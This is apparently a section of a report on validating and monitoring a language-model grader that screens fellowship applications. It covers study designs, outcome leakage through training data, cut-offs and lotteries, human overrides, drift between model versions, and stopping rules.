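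| Admit some applicants at random from below the cut-off | Places for higher scorers; one or more cohorts | Higher-scoring applicants lose places | How well rejected applicants would have done |
| Pool data across organisations | Shared rubrics and legal agreements; a year or more | Personal data leave the organisation | Average validity, and how much it varies |

Rescoring past cohorts is the cheapest design, and range restriction is milder because the grader played no part in choosing those fellows. The biggest danger is that the model's training data includes information about how the fellows turned out. Also, people who applied before chatbots became common wrote their own answers, so a good result may not carry over to current applicants. Staff should also check that their privacy notice covers the new use.

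In a concurrent study, current fellows answer the application questions, and staff compare the grader's scores with existing ratings of the fellows. The scores may reflect what the fellows learned during the fellowship rather than what they could do when they applied. The Guidelines raise this problem for any skill that people learn on the job. Current fellows also have less reason than applicants to try hard or to exaggerate. They should take part voluntarily, and their managers should never see the results.

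Sackett and colleagues suggest an improvement they had not seen in textbooks, which is to test applicants at the same time as current employees but not use the applicants' scores for selection. The organisation then has the spread of scores in both groups, which it needs for a correction, without waiting for a new cohort to finish.

Admitting some people from below the cut-off gives the strongest evidence. The organisation could fill 108 places with the highest scorers and the other 12 with people drawn at random from the remaining 1,092 applicants. If the grader's validity is .35, the top scorers should perform about 0.7 standard deviations better than the randomly chosen fellows. The study would detect a gap of that size about 64% of the time with one cohort and about 90% of the time with two. The comparison doesn't require a linear relationship between score and performance, or guesses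 about how rejected applicants would have performed.

Random selection would take places from 12 applicants per cohort who would otherwise have narrowly got in, and the work they would have done would be lost. At a validity of .35, filling a place at random lowers expected performance in that place by about half a standard deviation. A lottery among the applicants ranked 109th to 360th would lower it much less, but the performance difference to detect would also be smaller, so the study would need about six cohorts.

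*Predictive validities* goes further and proposes collecting outcomes for a complete applicant pool. It responds to ethical objections by arguing that an admission test that may have low validity also treats applicants unfairly, every year. This is a good response to the objection that a lottery is arbitrary, but it doesn't justify giving people work they can't safely do. The organisation should announce the lottery in its application notice, keep mentors from knowing who was admitted through it, and exclude roles with access to sensitive systems. The Guidelines do not require anyone to hire people for a study.

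In a study that Zimmermann and colleagues describe, learner drivers took the practical test even if they had failed the theory test. The researchers could then hide the practical results of those who had failed and check whether a missing-data method recovered the true correlation between the two tests. The method recovered it well. An organisation that runs a lottery once could use the results in the same way to check whether it can trust corrections in later years.

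Pooling data helps organisations that have too few people to learn much from their own results. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, for example, had only 27 conscripts who had finished their training, after several stages of selection. With 27 people, an observed correlation of .30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −.09 to .61. Four programmes with 85 fellows each could together reach 340 people in one year.

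Programmes that combine their results would have to use the same model, prompt, rubric and outcome measures, and they should calculate a correlation within each programme first. If scores and ratings were unrelated within each of two equally large programmes, but one programme averaged a standard deviation higher on both, merging their data would produce a correlation of .20.

*Admission testing for higher education* combined several cohorts, assuming they shared the same true validity because the procedures and applicants were very similar. Separate organisations that pool their data can't safely assume this, so their analysis should estimate how much validity varies between them. The Guidelines encourage employers to cooperate on joint studies, and let an organisation use the results if its staff do substantially the same work. When jobs only partly overlap, Hough and Oswald favour synthetic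 validation, which estimates validity for a new job from evidence gathered elsewhere. For example, two programmes might share evidence about criticising experiments even if only one of them teaches programming.

An organisation that admits 120 people could sensibly start by rescoring past cohorts, which may expose a useless grader within weeks, and then run a shadow year. The lottery makes most sense once the grader decides who gets in, because range restriction is most severe then.

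### When the model already knows the outcome

Suppose a fellow applied in 2023 and wrote a well-known paper in 2024. If a model's training data run to 2026, they probably include the paper, its citations and the author's web page. When staff ask this model to score the 2023 application, it may connect the application to the later work and give a higher score. This problem, which researchers call leakage, makes the score look like a forecast even though the outcome was in the training data.

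Even a modest leak of information about who succeeded can produce a convincing result. Suppose a study includes 120 alumni, and the model recognises 20 of them because they became successful. These 20 perform one standard deviation better than the others, and recognition raises their scores by one standard deviation. Scores and performance will then correlate at about .13, even if they are otherwise unrelated. That is close to the .15 expected from a good grader after direct selection.

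Knowledge about ideas, as well as about people, can leak into a model's grades. An applicant in 2022 may have proposed a method that seemed eccentric but later became standard. A current model will rate the proposal as sensible even if the application is anonymised, whereas a reader in 2022 would have had to judge it without hindsight.

Staff redact the files to deal with the more obvious leak. They replace the names of applicants, referees and supervisors with invented ones, and remove email addresses, links, usernames and file metadata. They replace the titles of papers and software with short descriptions, such as "a first-author workshop paper on interpretability", and can replace universities and employers with broad categories. Someone else then searches the web for distinctive phrases from each file, since one sentence copied into a later paper can identify its author. The grader must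 not have web search.

Several tests can show whether redaction worked:

1. Give the grader only the real name and the year of application, and ask for a score. Any correlation with later performance must come from outside the application, though some of it may reflect a reputation that the person already had.
2. Show the model each redacted file with five project titles, one of which is the fellow's later work and four of which come from other fellows in the same field. With 100 files, chance alone gives about 20 correct matches, and 28 or more would occur less than 5% of the time. An applicant's interests are a legitimate clue, so a person who doesn't know the alumni should take the same test for comparison.
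3. Score every file with and without redaction. If real names raise the scores of alumni who later did well more than those of other alumni, the model is probably using what it knows about them.
4. Compare fellows whose results became public before the model's training data end with those whose results came later. Redaction removes some useful information from both groups, but only the first group can leak. A much larger fall in validity for that group points to leakage.

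A model that passes the second test may still be influenced by a familiar project that it can't match to a title. An older model whose training data end before the outcomes would avoid this problem, including hindsight about ideas, but it isn't the grader the organisation plans to use. MATS rescored CVs from two earlier cohorts and got weak results. It doesn't describe any redaction or test for leakage, but leakage would normally make a grader look better, so it is unlikely to explain those results.

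Scores saved at the time of application can't contain this kind of leak. The problem returns if the model becomes unavailable during a study and staff rescore the same applications with its successor.

### What would justify using the grader

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, because the right threshold depends on how much of the job the score covers, whether it has an adverse impact and what alternatives exist. The organisation therefore has to set its own standard in the registered plan. The Guidelines do rule out some common substitutes for evidence, including promotional material, testimonials and the reputation of a test's publisher.

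A reasonable standard would require a positive uncorrected correlation between the grader's scores and the blind expert reviews, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, in data not used to design the rubric. The grader should also predict better than the CV count. If it is to replace human readers, the interval for the difference in validity between it and them should rule out a loss larger than the organisation said it would accept. If it is to assist them, its scores combined with theirs should predict better than theirs alone. The plan should also include a test for differential prediction, although one or two cohorts will be too small for a conclusive result.

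Some results should count heavily against the grader even if the main correlation is significant. One is that its scores correlate with mentors' ratings but not with blind reviews, especially if mentors could have learned the scores. Another is that its scores predict performance when applications are rescored, but not after those applications are redacted, or not in the next cohort. If answer length predicts performance as well as the grader does, the organisation has no reason to pay for the grader.

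A failure to find a correlation is harder to interpret, and its meaning depends on the design. If the organisation selected directly on the score and the correlation among 340 fellows is exactly zero, the interval after correction still reaches about .25, so the grader could be fairly useful in the full pool. If randomly admitted applicants performed as well as the top scorers over two or three cohorts, that would be much stronger evidence against the grader. The Guidelines similarly treat a non-significant result as no reason to abandon further research on a method.

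An inconclusive result does not by itself justify continuing to use the grader for selection. The Guidelines allow an employer to keep using a method that isn't fully validated only if the employer already has substantial evidence of validity and is running a study to supply the rest. A well-designed work sample might meet the evidence requirement if the grader applies its checklist accurately. An organisation without such evidence can keep recording the grader's scores without acting on them, and add each new cohort to the study.

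## Setting the cut-off, the human role and the schedule of re-checks

Suppose the organisation's study goes fairly well, and staff estimate that the grader has a validity of .30 across all 1,200 applicants. That may be enough to reject hopeless applications, which the grader only has to recognise, but too little to fill 120 places from the top down, which requires telling strong applicants apart. Similarly, under the Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence that justifies pass/fail screening may not justify ranking.

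### Four uses of the same score

A low floor rejects only the weakest applications, and people read the rest. The Guidelines say that a cut-off should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the job (Code of Federal Regulations). For example, staff could reject applicants who found none of the three flaws in the experiment. If staff instead set the cut-off because they have time to read only 360 files, it reflects their capacity, and applicants below it may be able to do the work.

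There is rarely an obvious score at which to set the cut-off. Among applicants who reached the mentors at MATS, mentors ranked 14% of those in the bottom 40% of composite scores, 24% of those in the next 40% and 37% of those in the top 20%. Because the chance of being ranked rose gradually with the score, any cut-off would have excluded some people whom mentors wanted.

Strict ranking admits the 120 highest scorers, but small score differences near the cut-off barely predict who will perform better. At a validity of .30, the applicant ranked 120th would outperform the one ranked 150th about 51% of the time.

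A lottery among everyone above a floor avoids these false distinctions but is somewhat less accurate. Compared with strict ranking, drawing all 120 fellows at random from the top 360 would lower their average performance by about 0.18 standard deviations. If staff admitted the top 60 outright and drew the other 60 from the next 180, the loss would be only about 0.04. A partial lottery also reduces the reward for polishing an answer to gain one more point. If the grader's validity were .50, the full lottery would lower average performance by about 0.30 standard deviations, which is harder to justify.

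The organisation can also show the score to reviewers as advice. This is easier to defend than automatic rejection only if reviewers actually read the low-scoring applications. They also need to know whether the advice suits their own area. At MATS, streams ranked only six applicants whom the language model had recommended rejecting, but three of the six came from one stream. That stream ranked three of its 11 applicants recommended for rejection (27%) and 22 of its 152 recommended for consideration (14%). These numbers are small, but bad advice to one stream could easily go unnoticed in an average across 46.

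### What a screen loses and what it saves

The table gives the share of the top 5% of performers who would pass a screen, assuming scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution. Amazon's results suggest a validity of about .17 after correction for noisy ratings.

| Applicants the screen keeps | Validity .17 | Validity .30 | Validity .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 70% | 81% | 88% | 96% |
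| Top 50% | 64% | 74% | 88% |
| Top 30% | 43% | 54% | 72% |
| Top 20% | 31% | 41% | 58% |

The top 5% of 1,200 applicants is 60 people. A screen that keeps 30% of applicants would lose about 28 of those 60 if its validity were .30, and about 17 if it were .50. Reading every file would take 300 hours at 15 minutes each, and the screen would save 210 of those hours.

The first rejections lose the fewest of the 60 per hour saved. At a validity of .30, rejecting the lowest 360 applicants saves 90 hours and loses about seven of the 60. Rejecting the next 480 saves another 120 hours but loses about 21 more.

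These losses are smaller than they look, because human readers would also have turned down many of the same people. Suppose careful readers also have a validity of .30, and their scores correlate .50 with the grader's. If they read all 1,200 files and choose 120 people, they will admit only about 15 of the 60. With only 90 hours, they could either skim every file in four and a half minutes or carefully read 360 files chosen by the grader. Nobody has good data on how much skimming lowers validity in research selection, so the table's validity of .20 for skimmed files is an assumption.

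| Method | Reading time | Top performers admitted, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file carefully | 300 hours | 15 |
| Skim every file | 90 hours | 11 |
| Screen with a grader of validity .30, then read carefully | 90 hours | 16 |
| Screen with a grader of validity .17, then read carefully | 90 hours | 14 |
| Draw 360 files at random, then read carefully | 90 hours | 10 |

Screening does slightly better than reading every file carefully because it adds a second, partly independent opinion. Screening with a useless grader does about as badly as skimming. The value of screening therefore depends on what staff would otherwise do, and an organisation with time to read every file carefully gains little from using the grader to reject people. It could use the grader's scores as a second opinion instead.

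### Combining scores with human judgement

An organisation with several scores for each applicant can combine them with a fixed formula or ask people to weigh them up. Psychologists call these mechanical and holistic combination. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods across 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts who weighed up the scores had all the information the formula used, and sometimes more.

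| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The formula would correctly rank about 65% of random pairs of applicants by job performance, and the experts about 59%. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30% of applicants, combining the information by judgment instead of by formula loses about a quarter of the extra good hires that selection could have produced.

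People do worse mainly because they are inconsistent. An expert may give great weight to publications for one applicant and almost ignore them for the next. If the expert has no useful insight beyond what the formula captures, the validity of the expert's judgement is

G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is the validity of the best formula, G is how closely the expert's usual weights match that formula, and Rₛ is how consistently the expert applies them. With Rₑ = .44, G = .85 and Rₛ = .75, the validity of the expert's judgements is .28. A formula that always applied the expert's usual weights would have an Rₛ of 1 and a validity of .37. This is why a statistical model of an expert's past judgements tends to predict better than the expert.

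The gap may be smaller than .44 against .28 suggests. Many of the formulas had weights fitted to the data, and when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest adjustment for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Human judgement also predicted better in one sample of 38 students, where faculty ratings correlated .74 with academic achievement and the formula .54. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas predicting human health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average, but clearly better in only 33% to 47% of studies.

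The research supports scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores with fixed weights, whoever does the scoring. It doesn't show that a language model judges applications better than a human reader. A model that gives a whole application one overall score is also making a holistic judgement, and may also weigh things differently from one applicant to the next. Earlier reviews that Kuncel and colleagues cite found that people collect information well but combine it less well, so an interviewer's rating can be one of the scores in the formula. A small programme can take its weights from published research or from several experts.

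### Whether people should override the grader

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is the largest study of overrides in hiring. Fifteen companies introduced a test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test labelled applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the labels but could hire anyone. They made an exception when, for example, they hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job.

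Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Employment was 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. This could have happened because some managers had weak green applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues also compared applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds and about 4% longer than yellows, though the estimate for yellows was too noisy to rely on. There was no sign that people hired as exceptions were more productive while they stayed.

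The data don't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned down an offer. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, and cite Li and Agha's evidence that expert reviewers add information about scientific proposals. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied generally did not supervise the people they hired, whereas a research mentor does and may know which applicants would suit a particular project.

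Overrides are most justified when a reader knows a fact that the grader missed. For example, the file converter may have dropped a page, or an applicant's method may be sound but absent from the checklist. In their review, Zhao and Wei found no work showing that a system could safely make final hiring decisions by itself.

People who can override a grader may still follow its bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview, with about a minute for each qualified résumé to imitate real screening. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When simulated AI advice for well-paid jobs favoured white candidates 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the advice always favoured one group, participants followed it in about 90% of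 cases. Even people who called the advice poor changed their choices in some conditions.

The experiment probably overstates how far experienced staff would follow bad advice. The researchers recruited and paid the participants through an online platform, and the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and paid them according to how well the people they chose performed. The professionals chose between pairs of applicants with no AI, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

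The professionals followed each system in 55% of cases, even though they knew the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Since guessing would match the advice about half the time, they seem to have deferred much less than Wilson's participants. They still failed to correct the generic system's bias, and some overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

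The order in which recruiters and the AI work may also matter. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Recruiters who looked at AI recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the most gender-balanced lists, and the AI alone produced less balanced lists than recruiters alone. But recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often according to how hard the job was to fill, so differences between the jobs may partly explain these results. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given a high-quality AI, perhaps because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

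A sensible compromise is for readers to score each file before they see the grader's score. If the two scores each have a validity of .30 and correlate .50, their average has a validity of about .35. If readers see the grader's score first and drift towards it until the correlation reaches .90, the average has a validity of only about .31, and the organisation has paid readers for scores that add little to the grader's.

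Staff can limit overrides to facts that the scores could not reflect, and require a written reason before anyone discusses the applicant. For example, they could override a score because the grader did not receive the applicant's code, but not because someone had a good feeling about her. They should also record what happens to people admitted through overrides. After several cohorts, the organisation may learn which staff members' overrides admit people who do well.

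### Why a new model version needs new evidence

An organisation validates the scores of one model with one prompt and rubric. A new version of the model may apply the same rubric differently, even if it is better at most tasks. Companies also replace models quickly. According to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

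That study asked models from three companies to judge papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points from an earlier to a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points with a similar change of Gemini version. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. A grader can therefore give very consistent scores until its model changes.

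Newer versions are not always stricter, and a change in strictness is the easiest problem to fix. If every score falls by two points, staff can lower the cut-off by two. But moving the cut-off can't correct a change in the order of applicants or a loss of detail in the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a proposal-review system in which the only change was from version 3.1 to 3.2 of Mistral Small. The new version tied 93% of proposals on one score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced. Random selection would have replaced 70%.

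Even if the old and new scores correlate .90, about a fifth of the people in the old top 30% will fall outside the new one. If the old scores had a validity of .30 and the new ones predict performance only through what they share with the old, the new validity is .27. It could also be higher, because a better model's scores may reflect something relevant that the old scores did not. The organisation can test the new validity by rescoring the applications of fellows whose results it already has, with the precautions against leakage described earlier.

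Keeping the old version avoids the problem for a while, and a résumé-scoring project at Dartmouth uses open-weight models for this reason. But an old model may become easier for applicants to manipulate, so a frozen grader still needs to be checked.

### Running checks and conditions for stopping

Staff should decide in advance which results would make them stop using the scores, because a bad result is tempting to explain away in the middle of a selection round. The thresholds below are examples for the organisation with 1,200 applicants.

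| Check | When | Stop using the scores if |
|---|---|---|
| Blind reading of 100 rejected files | Each round, before applicants hear the result | Readers put more than 10 in their top tenth |
| Rescoring 50 fixed files | Before each round and after any change to the model, prompt or rubric | The average moves by more than a point, or more than 4 of the top 15 files change |
| Score distribution | Weekly while applications are open | More than half of all scores have the same value |
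| Appeals | After each round | Readers overturn more than 10% of rejections |
| Validation study | The date in the registered plan | The grader misses the standard set there |

For the blind reading, staff choose 100 rejected applications at random and mix them with 50 that passed, so that readers can't tell which is which. The reading takes about 38 hours. Some disagreement is normal. If the readers' scores correlate .50 with the grader's and the screen keeps 30%, readers should place about 5% of rejected applicants in their own top tenth. At that rate, more than 10 of the 100 would land there only about 1% of the time. The check measures agreement with readers rather than performance, but it covers people who otherwise disappear from the records. MATS's finding about its model's rejections included only people who had already passed the gate, so it left out the 1,187 applicants the gate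 had removed.

The fixed files should cover the whole range of scores, with plenty near the cut-off. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that a version upgrade could move scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the audit. Twenty files may be too few near a strict cut-off, though. If s is the standard deviation of the change in a file's score between runs, n files give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of

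2.80 × s / √n

With s at 2.1 points out of 25, that is 1.3 points for 20 files and about 0.8 for 50. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, an unnoticed fall of 1.3 points would reduce the share who pass from 30% to about 20%.

The fixed files also help explain changes in the distribution of new scores. If the average for new applicants rises but the fixed files' scores stay the same, the applicants or the tools they use have probably changed. If the fixed files' scores also rise, the grader has changed. Providers may alter a model without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such a change by telling the same model to choose the lower of two scores whenever it is unsure.

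An appeal route catches mistakes that only the applicant can recognise, such as a missing attachment. Under the Guidelines, employers should give applicants a reasonable opportunity to retake a test (Code of Federal Regulations), which for a work sample means having a second version ready. Someone who hasn't seen the original score should read the appeal. If 10% of the 840 rejected applicants appealed, reading their files would take 21 hours. Confident applicants are probably more likely to appeal, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that the grader makes few mistakes.

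Name-swap tests and outcome audits should follow the same schedule, since a new version of the grader may treat groups differently even if its average score stays the same. The organisation should also give one person, ideally someone who did not build the grader, the authority to stop it, and decide what will replace it if that happens. With 1,200 files waiting and no readers available, staff will be under pressure to keep using a grader that has failed. They could finish the round without it by screening applicants against a few checkable requirements, then holding a lottery among those who pass for places in the human review.
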